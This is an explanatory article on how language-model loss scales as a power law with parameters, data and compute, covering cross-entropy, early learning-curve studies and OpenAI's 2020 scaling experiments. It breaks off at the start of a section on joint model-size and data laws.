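# Power-law scaling of language model loss with parameters, data and compute

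## Loss, power laws and the quantities being scaled

A language model is a program that predicts text. When its developers make it larger, train it on more text or use more computation to train it, its error on text outside the training set falls smoothly, close to a power law. The trend is regular enough that developers often fit a curve to results from small models and use it to plan large ones.

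Researchers call such a curve a scaling law. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, ranks the discovery of scaling laws among the most important empirical results in deep learning. Researchers usually describe the trend with a power law. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 of them used one, though most of the papers left out details needed to reproduce the fit.

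### Next-token prediction and cross-entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments at OpenAI that used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model uses the preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

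The measure of error is cross-entropy. Take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, take the negative natural logarithm of it, and average over all T tokens in the text:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A token has a loss of 0 nats if the model gave it a probability of 1, and 0.69 nats if the probability was one half. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

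Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With each word as one token and probabilities invented here, a model starting from "I" might assign 0.1 to "really", 0.5 to "like" and 0.02 to "chocolate". The negative log probabilities are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.91 nats, so the loss, which is their average, is 2.30 nats per token. If the probability of "chocolate" rose to 0.04 and the others stayed the same, the loss would drop to 2.07.

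Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. In the example it is e^2.30, or 10, so the model does as well on average as a random choice among ten equally likely tokens. The better model has a perplexity of 7.9. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats. Some papers plot the loss as "log-perplexity".

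The loss has to be measured on text that is new to the model. Hanada (2026) explains in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that a network could memorize its training data and answer perfectly on it, yet be useless on new data. Kaplan and colleagues therefore held out 660 million tokens from a collection of about 23 billion and measured the loss on those, which is called the test loss. Weng states the scaling law for the training loss instead. The difference is small when a model goes through its training text only once, because every passage is still new to the model when it makes its predictions.

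A good predictor is also a good compressor. A token with probability p takes −log2(p) bits to encode, so dividing the loss in nats by ln 2 gives the average code length in bits per token. In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) used three Qwen3 models to compress a megabyte of English news from 2026, a year after the models were released. The 0.6-billion-parameter model compressed the text to about 10% of its original size, the 4-billion model to 8.2% and the 14-billion model to 7.5%, compared with 38% for the standard compression program gzip. These figures exclude the size of the models themselves, the smallest of which takes up about 600 megabytes. The results show that loss falls with model size and that the gains diminish, but three models are too few to determine the shape of the curve.

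In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes a language model interchangeably as a compressor or a predictor of a very large body of text. Neither description covers everything that people want from a finished AI system. After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and writing working code. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. Raschka notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it striking how well the two correlate.

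### Model size, data size and compute

Model size, N, is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Studies differ on whether to count the embedding parameters, which form a table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the losses of models with different numbers of layers then fell on a single curve.

For their models, N is about 12 × (number of layers) × (width)^2, where the width is the number of values representing each token inside the network. With 2 layers and a width of 128, N is roughly 390,000, while the token table holds 6.4 million parameters. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, N is nearly 1.5 billion and the table adds only 80 million, about 5%. Counting the table therefore makes a small model many times larger but barely changes a large one, so any fit that includes very small models is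 sensitive to whether the table is counted.

Data size, D, is the number of training tokens, which can mean either the unique tokens in the dataset or all the tokens the model processes, including repeats. A standard run in the 2020 experiments had 250,000 steps of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. This came to 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over the full dataset. Kaplan and colleagues used D for the size of the dataset and used the number of steps to calculate compute separately.

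Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, uses about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses about 4. The total is about 6, so for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, counting repeats, C ≈ 6ND.

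A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text thus takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The formula omits the attention operations that increase with the length of the context, the text the model can draw on. In a model of width 1,600 with a context of 1,024 tokens, these operations add about 5%. With much longer contexts, they are no longer negligible.

The formula also links the three quantities, so a developer with a fixed C can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Much of the practical interest in scaling laws is in finding the best split. The compute frontier is the lowest loss that any such split achieves at each value of C. A law in N alone describes only how loss falls with model size when data and training time are not limiting factors.

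### Power laws with and without a constant

In the simplest scaling law, loss is proportional to a power of the quantity that grows:

L = aX^(−α)

X can be N, D or C. The exponent α sets how fast the loss falls as X grows, and the coefficient a sets the overall size of the loss. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − α log X, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why researchers plot scaling laws on log-log axes, where equal steps along an axis multiply the value by a fixed factor.

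The other common form adds a constant:

L = E + aX^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, the level that the curve approaches as X grows without limit, and L − E is the reducible loss. On log-log axes, the plot of L against X bends and flattens toward E. Plotting L − E instead gives a straight line, log(L − E) = log a − α log X.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a is 4, E is 2 and α is 0.301, so that the power-law term halves with every tenfold increase in X.

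| X | 4X^(−0.301) | 2 + 4X^(−0.301) | Change in the second law from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 6.00 | |
| 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 | −33% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 3.00 | −25% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 2.50 | −17% |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 2.25 | −10% |

If the law is fitted without a constant to only the five losses in the third column, the best straight line on log-log axes has an exponent of about 0.11, barely a third of the true one. Extended to X = 1,000,000, the line predicts a loss of 1.26. The true value is 2.06, and the true curve never falls below 2.

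The same mistake is possible with real data. According to Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, early fits assumed a floor of zero, which biased their exponents. Even when both forms are fitted to the same models, the exponent from the first describes how fast the whole loss falls over the range of the data, while the exponent from the second describes how fast the reducible part falls.

### What a small exponent means

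The exponents for language models are small. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.076 for model size N, using the form without an additive constant. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076) ≈ 0.949, a drop of about 5%, and a tenfold increase reduces it by about 16%. Halving the loss requires increasing N by a factor of 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,100. With their exponent of 0.050 for compute, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

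A 5% reduction in loss is a larger improvement than it sounds because the loss is a logarithm. If the loss starts at 3 nats, doubling N lowers it to 2.85 and reduces the perplexity from 20 to 17. Over a document of a thousand tokens, the loss falls by a total of about 150 nats, so the larger model assigns the actual document a probability roughly 10^67 times higher. These figures don't measure how much more useful the larger model is.

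A small exponent also makes a power law hard to tell from other slowly falling curves. Chang's course slides, *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, describe the 2020 result as a loss that falls in a straight line while size grows exponentially. That is a logarithmic law, in which each tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by the same amount, whereas under a power law it lowers the loss by the same fraction. If a power law with exponent 0.076 and a logarithmic law agree at both ends of a hundredfold range in N, they differ by only 1.5% in the middle, which modest measurement errors could hide. Over a millionfold range, they differ by 14%. The range an experiment covers therefore matters as much as the smoothness of its curve. Kaplan and colleagues reported trends over six orders of magnitude in N but only a little over two in D, so their case for a power law is stronger for model size than for data.

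### What the constant E stands for

A power law without an additive constant cannot hold indefinitely, because its predicted loss falls toward zero, and a model with zero loss would have to predict every next token with certainty. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their trends, but wrote that the trends had to flatten before reaching zero.

Information theory gives the reason. The expected cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

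L = H + KL

H is the entropy of the text, the loss of an ideal predictor that knew the true probability of every continuation. If the word after "I really like" is always one of four equally likely words, even the ideal predictor has a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, at that position. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so no amount of scale can bring the loss below H, and in theory E equals H.

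In practice, E is estimated by fitting a curve to the losses of models that are all still above the floor, because nobody knows the true probabilities of human text and H cannot be calculated directly. The fitted constant also includes any other loss that does not shrink as the models grow, such as loss from a context too short to hold the information that would settle the next word. Liu is careful to say that the floor contains at least the average entropy of the next-token distributions. A fitted E is thus weak evidence about language itself, and both E and the coefficient depend on the choice of text and tokenizer.

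This is one reason the exponent gets most of the attention. A commenter on the forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* used a physicist's term, calling the constant and the coefficients "non universal", and said the exponent has more to do with the model, the training scheme and the problem. Whether real exponents are that stable is an empirical question.

Researchers have gathered five kinds of evidence on how language model loss scales. They have trained sets of models under controlled conditions, varying size, data and compute. They have refitted other researchers' published results, and compared exponents between labs and datasets. They have tested whether laws fitted to small runs predict the loss of much larger ones. They have also measured loss separately on individual tokens, languages and kinds of text. Theories of why loss should follow a power law have to account for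 these results.

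## Learning-curve experiments before 2020

Researchers plotted learning curves, which show error against the amount of training data, decades before large language models existed. Most early curves were for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and error usually meant the share of inputs the program got wrong.

### Extrapolating to save training time

In the early 1990s, training one network on a full dataset could take weeks. In *Learning Curves* (1993), Cortes, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed a way to reject poor classifiers early. One task at the lab was recognizing handwritten digits.

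The obvious shortcut is to train every candidate on a small sample and keep the one with the lowest error. This fails when learning curves cross. In an illustration that Cortes and colleagues drew, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 training examples loses its lead once there are more than 15,000. They therefore trained each classifier on several small samples and fitted a curve to both of its errors, with D as the number of training examples:

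test error = a + bD^(−α)

training error = a − bD^(−α)

As the training set size D grows, the training error rises and the test error falls, and both approach the limit a. Their sum is 2a, and their difference is 2bD^(−α), which is a straight line on log-log axes. Because a cancels in the subtraction, researchers can measure the slope without first estimating a. This method doesn't work for a language model trained on its text only once, since its training and test losses are nearly equal.

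The main test used a modified version of LeNet, a digit-recognition network. Cortes and colleagues used three training runs on at most 12,000 examples to predict that its error when trained on the full set of 60,000 would be less than half the original LeNet's. The full training run then took three weeks, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

Theorists had calculated exponents between 0.5 and 1 for simple classifiers, and the results of these experiments matched. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues found the predicted exponent of 1 in small networks with plenty of training examples. Cortes and colleagues also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no theory of the time explained.

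### A billion words and more

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, studied programs that choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the correct word, so they needed no hand labeling and could train on a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task. They tested four learning methods on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and averaged the results over ten sets of confusable words. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training words and was still rising at a billion.

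That line cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) interpreted the same curves as a power law in the error rate. As the training data grew from a million to a billion words, the error rate for choosing between "then" and "than" fell from 3.8% to 1.2%, and the rate for "among" and "between" fell from 18.2% to 9.8%. If both followed power laws, the exponents were about 0.16 and 0.09, a large difference for two versions of the same task.

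In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill showed that results from a narrow range of training-set sizes can mislead. On a linear axis that stopped at a million words, the curve seemed to be leveling off. The ranking of the methods also changed with more data. A very simple method, which counted only the words on either side of the gap, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. They also examined a sample of the errors one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the informative neighboring word had never appeared in training, so more text could help. In 42%, the nearby words were not enough to settle the choice, so more text would help only if the program could also use more of the context.

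The largest text collections of the period were used to train n-gram models, which count how often each short sequence of words occurs. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained such models on up to 2 trillion tokens and stored up to 300 billion sequences. To score "chocolate" after "I really like", such a model looks up how often the full sequence occurs. If it never does, the model drops the first word and looks up "really like chocolate", then "like chocolate", applying a penalty each time, until it finds a sequence that occurs.

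Brants and colleagues named their version of this procedure "Stupid Backoff". They found that its quality approached that of Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more elaborate and computationally demanding method, as the training data increased. Banko and Brill's simplest program, by contrast, fell behind as its training data increased. Brants's group explained in a 2008 patent application that Stupid Backoff uses relative frequencies directly as scores, without normalizing them to add up to 1. The scores are therefore not probabilities and do not give a cross-entropy to plot on a scaling curve. An n-gram model's table also grows with its training text, which makes it hard to separate the effects of model size and data.

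### Four fields at Baidu

Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu ran experiments on translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of GPU time. For each task, they took a leading network design, shuffled the training data and drew samples, each roughly twice as large as the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each sample, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on a fixed held-out set, and often tuned other training settings too. D is the sample size, not counting repeated passes over the data. Model size grows with D along the curve.

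| Task | Measure of error | Exponent for data | Growth exponent of the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | |
| Predicting words | Cross-entropy | 0.066–0.070 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Predicting characters | Cross-entropy | 0.094–0.095 | 0.78–0.92 |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | 0.350 | 0.57 |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.296–0.299 | |

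The error fell as a power law in every field tested, which is strong evidence that this scaling is not specific to text. The exponents are less comparable across fields than they look because they depend on how error is measured. For the same image networks, the exponent was 0.309 when only the first guess counted and 0.488 when any of five guesses could be right.

Learning-curve exponents depend on whether model size is fixed or can increase with the amount of data. Two translation models of fixed size had exponents of 0.360 and 0.300, in fits that included a constant for the error that remained when the model ran out of capacity. The curve through the best model at each data size had an exponent of only 0.128.

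The exponents for language are all far below the 0.5 or 1 that theorists had predicted. Hestness and colleagues gave 0.0656 as the typical exponent for predicting words. With that exponent, doubling the text lowers the loss by 4.4%, and halving the loss takes nearly 40,000 times as much text.

The word models were trained on 0.1% to 40% of the Billion Word Dataset, a public collection of English text. Under the fitted power law, the loss falls by only about a third over this 400-fold range. A logarithmic law that matched the power law at both ends would differ from it by about 2% in the middle, so the data are weak evidence for a power law in particular.

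When the losses of larger runs began to drift above the fitted power law, Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poor training settings and searched for better ones, which closed much of the gap. This was sensible because larger models are harder to train. But since runs that missed the curve got extra tuning, the final fit looks somewhat better than it would have otherwise, which further weakens it as evidence for a power law.

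#### Three regions of the curve

Hestness and colleagues divided a full learning curve into three regions. In the small data region, a model does no better than guessing. Their image networks stayed in this region when trained on fewer than about 25 images for each of 1,000 categories, with a cross-entropy of around 6.9 nats, the value for random guessing. In the power-law region, which comes next, each additional example helps the model predict new ones.

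The last is the irreducible error region, where the curve flattens toward a floor. Mislabeled examples can raise that floor. Hestness and colleagues reached this region only in toy problems. They expected it in real tasks too, but they fitted the language curves without a constant term for the floor.

#### Architecture and model size

Changing the network or how it was trained moved the curve up or down but hardly changed its slope. At every data size, four-layer word models had about 1.5% higher loss than two-layer ones. For character models, switching the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, lowered the loss by about 5% and changed the exponent only from 0.0936 to 0.0954. Two very different speech networks had exponents within about 1% of each other. A recurrent highway network, whose structure differs considerably from that of the other word models, had an exponent of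 0.070 in the paper's summary table, compared with 0.066 for the others. Over a 400-fold range of data sizes, that difference changes the loss by only 2% or 3%.

If the curves are parallel, the best design on a small sample is also the best on a large one, so Hestness and colleagues at Baidu suggested testing new architectures on small samples. Cortes and colleagues had warned against this, and Banko and Brill had seen the rankings change. The findings probably differ because the Baidu team compared strong neural networks and chose a new model size for every sample, whereas Banko and Brill's weakest program used only two neighboring words, however much text it was trained on. The Baidu language models were all recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a running summary forward. None was a transformer, the design behind later large language models, so whether another architecture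 could change the slope remained open.

The model size that best predicted held-out text grew more slowly than the amount of training data. For word-level models the exponent was 0.69, so ten times as much text called for a model about five times larger. The experiments did not limit training compute, so these sizes do not indicate how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data.

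### Error as a function of both sizes

In the Baidu experiments, Hestness and colleagues found that a speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million parameters improved until about 860 hours. They had no formula linking these plateaus to model size, but Rosenfeld and colleagues provided one in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019).

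The experiments covered a grid of model and data sizes on three language datasets and six image datasets. For language, model size decreased by factors of four, down to 1/4,096 of the full network, and data size decreased by factors of two, down to 1/32 of the full text, giving 42 combinations per dataset. The networks varied in width, and their other settings stayed fixed. The parameter count N excludes word embeddings, and D is the number of words in the training sample.

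With D fixed, the error fell roughly as a power of N and then leveled off at a value that depended on D. With N fixed, the same happened as D increased. The simplest formula with both properties is a sum:

S(N, D) = D^(−α) + bN^(−β) + c

As N grows, the second term vanishes and leaves a plateau at D^(−α) + c. To include the small data region, Rosenfeld and colleagues added a second step, which they wrote with complex numbers and which is equivalent to:

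L(N, D) = ε₀ S / √(S² + η²)

Here ε₀ is the error of a model that has learned nothing useful, and η sets the point where the loss begins to fall below ε₀. When S is much larger than η, the loss is close to ε₀. When S is much smaller, the loss is close to (ε₀/η)S, which is still a sum of two power laws and a constant. They chose this second step for convenience and did not present the formula as the true law. Most later joint loss laws kept the sum and dropped the second step.

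The table gives the fitted exponents for language. The last column comes from putting the fitted values into the full formula and letting N and D grow without limit.

| Dataset | Training words | Largest network | α (data) | β (model size) | Limit, nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.9 million | LSTM, 20 million parameters | 0.81 | 0.34 | 3.8 |
| WikiText-2 | 2 million | LSTM, 20 million parameters | 1.01 | 0.22 | 3.9 |
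| WikiText-103 | 100 million | Transformer-XL, 41 million parameters | 0.74 | 0.56 | 3.2 |

The LSTM is a recurrent network, and Transformer-XL is an early transformer. The data exponents are more than ten times Baidu's 0.066, mainly because this formula, unlike Baidu's, includes a floor on the loss.

WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share the same test text, yet the fitted limit is 3.9 nats for WikiText-2 and 3.2 for WikiText-103. The larger vocabulary of WikiText-103 should make its words harder to predict. The higher limit for WikiText-2 therefore reflects its small training set and the model, not a property of the text, so fitted limits should be interpreted with caution.

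The formula fit the measured losses well. Rosenfeld and colleagues repeatedly left out a tenth of the runs and predicted their losses from the rest. Across all the datasets, the average relative error was below 1%, with a standard deviation below 5%.

In a harder test, of extrapolation, they fitted the formula only to WikiText-103 runs with at most 1/16 of the full model size and 1/8 of the data, then predicted the runs that were larger in both respects. The average error was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. On ImageNet, a large image collection, the figures were 4.5% and 4.7%. The WikiText-103 result is impressive for a fit with six free parameters, though judging by the layout of the grid, they used 15 runs to predict only six. Predictions were poor when the small runs did little better than random guessing, as on several of the image datasets.

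Rosenfeld and colleagues also used the formula to find the model and dataset sizes that reach a given loss with the least compute, taking compute as proportional to N × D. At the optimum, α times the data term equals β times the model term, so the best N grows as D^(α/β). The fitted exponents for WikiText-103 give α/β = 1.3, so doubling the text requires a model about 2.5 times larger. For WikiText-2 the ratio is 4.6, and the model must be about 24 times larger. These ratios are too far apart to guide a real training run, and Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test either. They also kept the training settings fixed, so their experiments could not show how longer training would affect the loss for a given model and text. Hestness and colleagues discussed compute as a practical limit but did not fit a law to it either.

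## OpenAI's 2020 experiments varying model size, data and compute

In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate power laws relating a language model's loss to model size, data and training compute. They used one collection of text and mostly one type of network, the decoder-only transformer, in which each position can use only the tokens before it.

### The training runs

Kaplan and colleagues trained the models on WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval, as a rough sign that people had found the page interesting. The collection has 20.3 million documents and 96 gigabytes of text. When the same models were tested on other kinds of text, the loss was higher than on WebText2 but fell in parallel with it as the models grew.

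The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. A size of 768 corresponds to a single layer of width 8. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion unique tokens.

Nearly all the runs lasted 250,000 steps, with batches of 2^19 (about half a million) tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, rose for 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. Larger models needed a lower rate, so Kaplan and colleagues set it with a rule of thumb, 0.003239 − 0.0001395 ln N, where N is the number of parameters. This gives about 0.0013 for a million parameters and 0.0003 for 1.5 billion. It reaches zero at around 12 billion, so the rule can't be used for models of that size or larger. Memory limits also forced a switch to another optimizer above a billion parameters, so size is not the only difference between the largest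 models and the rest.

Kaplan and colleagues tried other learning-rate schedules on a model with 3 million parameters. The final loss hardly changed if the learning rate was high enough for long enough and ended near zero. Repeated runs differed by roughly 0.02 to 0.05 nats. This test covered only finished runs, but the compute law also relied on losses from partway through training, when the learning rate was still high. They acknowledged not trying higher learning rates for short runs, and later replications found errors in this part of the setup.

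### Three laws and their conditions

Each law describes the loss when only one quantity limits it. To isolate the effect of model size, Kaplan and colleagues trained networks close to convergence on the full dataset. Except possibly in the largest networks, they saw no overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training text and gets worse on new text.

To test the effect of data size, the OpenAI researchers trained one network, with 36 layers and a width of 1,280, on subsets of the text. They stopped each run when the test loss stopped falling (early stopping). One pass through the smallest subset takes only about 40 steps, so a full-length run would go through it about 6,000 times. To test the effect of compute, they took the lowest loss that any model size reached at each amount of compute, C.

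| Quantity | Fitted law | Condition | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size N | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | Ample text, training close to convergence | −16% |
| Data size D | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | Large model, early stopping | −20% |
| Compute C_min | L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C_min)^0.050 | Ample text, best model size, small batches | −11% |

The compute law uses units of petaflop-days, each equal to 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. In each law, the large constant is the value of N, D or C_min at which the predicted loss would be 1 nat. This value depends on the tokenizer, so it has no fundamental meaning.

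The conditions are easy to violate. The data law predicts a loss of 4.05 nats for 22 million tokens, and a larger model should not lower it. The network used for the data law has about 708 million parameters, for which the model-size law predicts 2.44 nats. The data law reaches that loss at 4.5 billion tokens, and with more text the network would be the main bottleneck. This may be why the data law covers little more than two orders of magnitude, although the training sets span three.

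Kaplan and colleagues also tried logarithms and other functions, and found that power laws fit much better. The result is more convincing for model size than for data, because the data law covers a much narrower range.

The OpenAI researchers left one-layer networks out of the fits for model size and compute because going from one layer to two produced a visible bump in the compute curve. They also left the largest unconverged models out of the model-size fit, but they report that including all of these models barely changes the fitted values.

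### Adjusting compute for batch size

At each training step, the optimizer averages the corrections suggested by all the tokens in a batch. If the batch is small, the average is noisy, and doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps needed, so the total compute hardly changes. If the batch is already large, the average is accurate and most of the extra tokens are wasted. The changeover happens around the critical batch size, which Kaplan and colleagues measured as

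B_crit = 2 × 10^8 / L^(1/0.21) tokens.

The critical batch size depends on the loss but not directly on the model size, and it doubles each time the loss falls by about 13%. The fixed batch of 2^19 tokens was therefore too large early in training. It was about twice the critical size when the loss was 4 nats, and half the critical size when the loss had fallen to 3 nats.

To correct for this, they estimated the compute that each run would have needed to reach the same loss with very small batches:

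C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

At a loss of 4 nats, C_min is about a third of the compute used, and at 3 nats it is about two thirds. The correction therefore shrinks the compute of small runs more than that of large ones, which stretches the curve along the compute axis and lowers the exponent from 0.057 to 0.050. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the unadjusted law predicts a 54% fall in loss, and the adjusted law predicts 50%.

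Kaplan and colleagues recommended the adjusted law for predictions. However, they calculated C_min from runs that used the larger batch. They also wrote that they were not especially confident in their formula for critical batch size at losses far outside the range they had tested.

Larger models reached any given loss after fewer tokens, so the best use of extra compute was mostly to enlarge the model. The best model size grew as C_min^0.73 and the number of tokens as C_min^0.27, so ten times the compute called for a model about five times larger but only about twice as much text. This split did not hold up well. As *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) recounts, Pearce and Song found in 2024 that small-scale experiments had caused discrepancies between this study and a major later one. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports, however, that with rigorous tuning, scaling laws hold even at a few million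 parameters, though extrapolating them takes care.

### Depth, width and other architectures

With N fixed, changing the shape of the network altered the loss by only a few percent. Kaplan and colleagues traded depth against width and varied the number of attention heads, which are parallel units that gather information from earlier tokens, and the width of the feed-forward layers that sit between the attention layers. The ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect, and a network with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only networks with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions departed clearly from the trend.

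A difference of a few percent due to a network's shape is small compared with the drop in loss from 4.0 nats at a million parameters to 2.3 at 1.5 billion. But the exponent is so small that lowering the loss by 3% through size alone takes a model about 1.5 times as large, so shape can still matter a good deal to someone paying for a large training run.

Kaplan and colleagues suggested that depth would matter little if a deep transformer effectively averaged the outputs of many shallower ones. In Liu's later theory, layers reduce error mainly through this kind of averaging, but width and depth contribute separate terms to the loss. The theory is compatible with the 2020 result because the sum of these terms changes slowly near the best ratio of width to depth.

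The type of network mattered more. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, on the same text and with the same context length as their transformers. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as transformers of the same size did, but were worse on later tokens, so the transformer's advantage depends on how much context the test provides.

OpenAI also tested recurrent transformers, which apply the same parameters several times. These performed slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse than those given the same compute. The two comparisons differ because the parameter count N includes each parameter only once, while every reuse adds compute.

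### The missing constant for text

None of the three laws has a constant for irreducible loss. Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the experiments to images, video and mathematics problems, and refitted the laws for language. For language they used results from OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the largest of which has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times more than any model in the first study:

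L(N) = (1.47 × 10^14 / N)^0.070

L(C) = (3.47 × 10^8 / C)^0.048, with C in petaflop-days

The exponents are close to the earlier 0.076 and 0.050, although the GPT-3 models were trained on a somewhat different mix of text and had twice the context length. Henighan and colleagues did not adjust their compute figures for batch size, so their 0.048 is not exactly the same quantity as the earlier 0.050.

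Henighan and colleagues needed a constant term to fit the loss for images, video and mathematics, but not for text, including image captions. The contrast is clearest with images of 8 by 8 pixels, where the loss followed 3.12 + (80/N)^0.24, with N the number of parameters. At a billion parameters the second term is only 0.02 nats, so the curve has flattened. The language curve had not, and they wrote that they could not yet meaningfully estimate the entropy of language. Even if the loss had flattened for the largest language models, the result would have been hard to interpret, because those models had not been trained to convergence.

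The fits without a constant are weak evidence that the floor for text is low. Suppose the true law has a constant E and agrees with the 2020 law for model size at both the two-layer network with 390,000 parameters and the largest network, with 1.5 billion. The table shows the exponent it would have and how far apart the two curves would be halfway between those sizes on a logarithmic axis.

| Constant E, nats | Exponent of the reducible loss | Gap in the middle, nats |
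|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.03 |
| 1.0 | 0.113 | 0.07 |
| 1.7 | 0.178 | 0.20 |

A loss floor of half a nat would be hard to see, because it would bend the curve away from a straight line by no more than the variation between repeated runs. But a floor of 1.7 nats should have been visible, unless some flaw in the training of the small or large models straightened the curve. The exponent is therefore less certain than it looks from the smooth plots.

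### The predicted breakdown

Kaplan and colleagues gave the entropy of text as one reason their laws had to fail. They also found that the data law and the compute law contradict each other at large scale.

The data law gives the best loss that a large model can reach with D tokens, however many times it trains on them. Under the recommended split, the number of tokens grows only as about C_min^0.26, so the data law's lower limit on the loss falls as roughly C_min^(−0.025). The compute law falls as C_min^(−0.050). Both are straight lines on log-log axes, and the compute law's is twice as steep, so they must cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a loss below the data law's limit. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to N and D together raised the same problem, because avoiding overfitting would require data to grow as C_min^0.54, faster than the C_min^0.26 of the recommended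 split.

They estimated that the lines cross at about 10^4 petaflop-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 operations, with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. That model would be nearly 700 times the size of the largest one they trained. They warned that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and their own formulas give crossings about that far apart. The paper gives the number of tokens as 2 × 10^10 × C_min^0.27 for small batches and 4 × 10^10 × C_min^0.26 for batches of the critical size. With the rounded constants in the table of laws, the first puts the crossing near 10^4 petaflop-days, and the second puts it near 10^5, at a loss of 1.5 nats.

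Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the laws must break down at or before the crossing. They conjectured that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in its text, which would make 1.7 nats per token a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

Henighan and colleagues found the same contradiction in image models and proposed a less dramatic explanation. A small model learns only part of what it could from its first pass through the data. Larger models learn more from that pass, until a second would add almost nothing. The compute curve would then bend to follow the data law, and further progress would depend more on new data. The training curves of the GPT-3 models did move closer to the data law as the models grew, but the comparison is approximate because the data law came from the earlier study's text and shorter context.

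Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly 600 times the compute at the estimated crossing. Developers have also increased the amount of text faster than OpenAI recommended in 2020. Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, say the common form of the compute law applies to a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Model size and data then both grow as C^0.5, and the limit from the data law falls as C^(−0.048), almost the same rate as in the compute law. This moves the crossing to much higher compute, so the 2020 estimate depended heavily on a split between model size and data that developers no longer use.

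The common form of the scaling law that Bu and colleagues describe includes a constant for irreducible loss, which the 2020 laws lacked. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, the reducible loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.091), whereas the 2020 exponent of 0.050 applies to the total loss.

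## Grid experiments and the joint dependence on model size and data

The 2020 power laws for model size and data each describe the loss when only that factor limits performance. In most real training runs, both factors do. Researchers measure their combined effect by training a grid of models, with many sizes N and many amounts of text D, and fitting a joint loss law L(N, D) to the results.

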